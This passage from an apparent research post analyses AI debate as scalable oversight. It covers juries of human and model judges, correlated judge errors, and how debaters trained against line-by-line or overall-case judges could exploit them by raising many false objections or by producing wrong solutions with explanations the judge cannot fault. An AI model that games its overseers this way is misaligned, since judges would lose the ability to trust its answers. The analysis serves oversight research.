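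Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how an oversight scheme could stay safe if its human judges are systematically wrong about some things. Such a scheme has to assume a limit on how often they are wrong. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone would set that limit. Testing judges on ordinary questions would not establish it, because a trained debater won't confine itself to them.

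### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges. In the example above, suppose three jurors are each wrong about 5% of claims, and they make their errors independently. A majority will be wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and a liar with 20 options will find a winning one about 14% of the time. If all three jurors are wrong about the same claims, the liar's chance is still 64%.

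If jurors share a bias, a jury can be worse than one person. When each of three jurors has a 60% chance of falling for a certain kind of argument, a majority falls for it 65% of the time, and the majority of a much larger jury almost always will.

Model judges seem to make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of combining them into a jury. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct, and its best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Under the study's formula, a jury of three reduces the random variation in its members' errors by two-thirds if those errors are independent, but by only 13% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

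More varied juries may do better. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges, drawn from five different models, from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The judges in the varied panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Nobody had trained the debaters to beat these panels.

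Giving more weight to confident jurors worked well in the human voting groups, and the UK AI Security Institute lists a similar idea for training as an open question. In training, this could backfire because the debater would gain most by making mistaken jurors feel certain.

### Training against a fixed way of judging

None of these experiments compared judges who follow the exchanges with judges who follow the overall case, but the results suggest what debaters would learn from each kind of judge.

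If a judge works line by line and rejects any solution with an objection that seems valid, a critic can win by raising many false objections. If each one has a 10% chance of fooling the judge, five will defeat a correct solution 41% of the time, and 30 will do so 96% of the time. The critic would therefore learn to raise as many objections as possible. A word limit reduces the number of objections but doesn't make the judge better at assessing them.

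Such a judge would also reject right answers when the solution contains a mistake. In the mathematics debates, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. After the critic finds a real flaw, the judge may still have to solve the problem to know who is right. That removes much of the advantage of settling a debate on a single disputed line.

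A judge who follows the overall case would make the opposite mistake. Suppose 2% of a model's wrong solutions come with an explanation that this judge can't fault. The judge would seem 98% reliable in a test on ordinary wrong solutions, but training would reward those 2%, and the model would learn to produce more of them. The puzzle judges, who checked answers against the proposer's own rule, would be especially easy to exploit this way.

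Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model bad reasoning rather than only withholding a reward. This favours strict line-by-line judging. But if judging is so strict that the critic wins almost every debate, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward, and the solver has little to learn from.

They also suggest a way to combine the two. The judge would compare the proposer's account with the critic's, then name the strongest check that would distinguish them. For the puzzle with the four copies, that check would have been the worked example nobody had mentioned. The judge would have to choose the check, because a trained debater would learn to suggest one that its own account was sure to pass.
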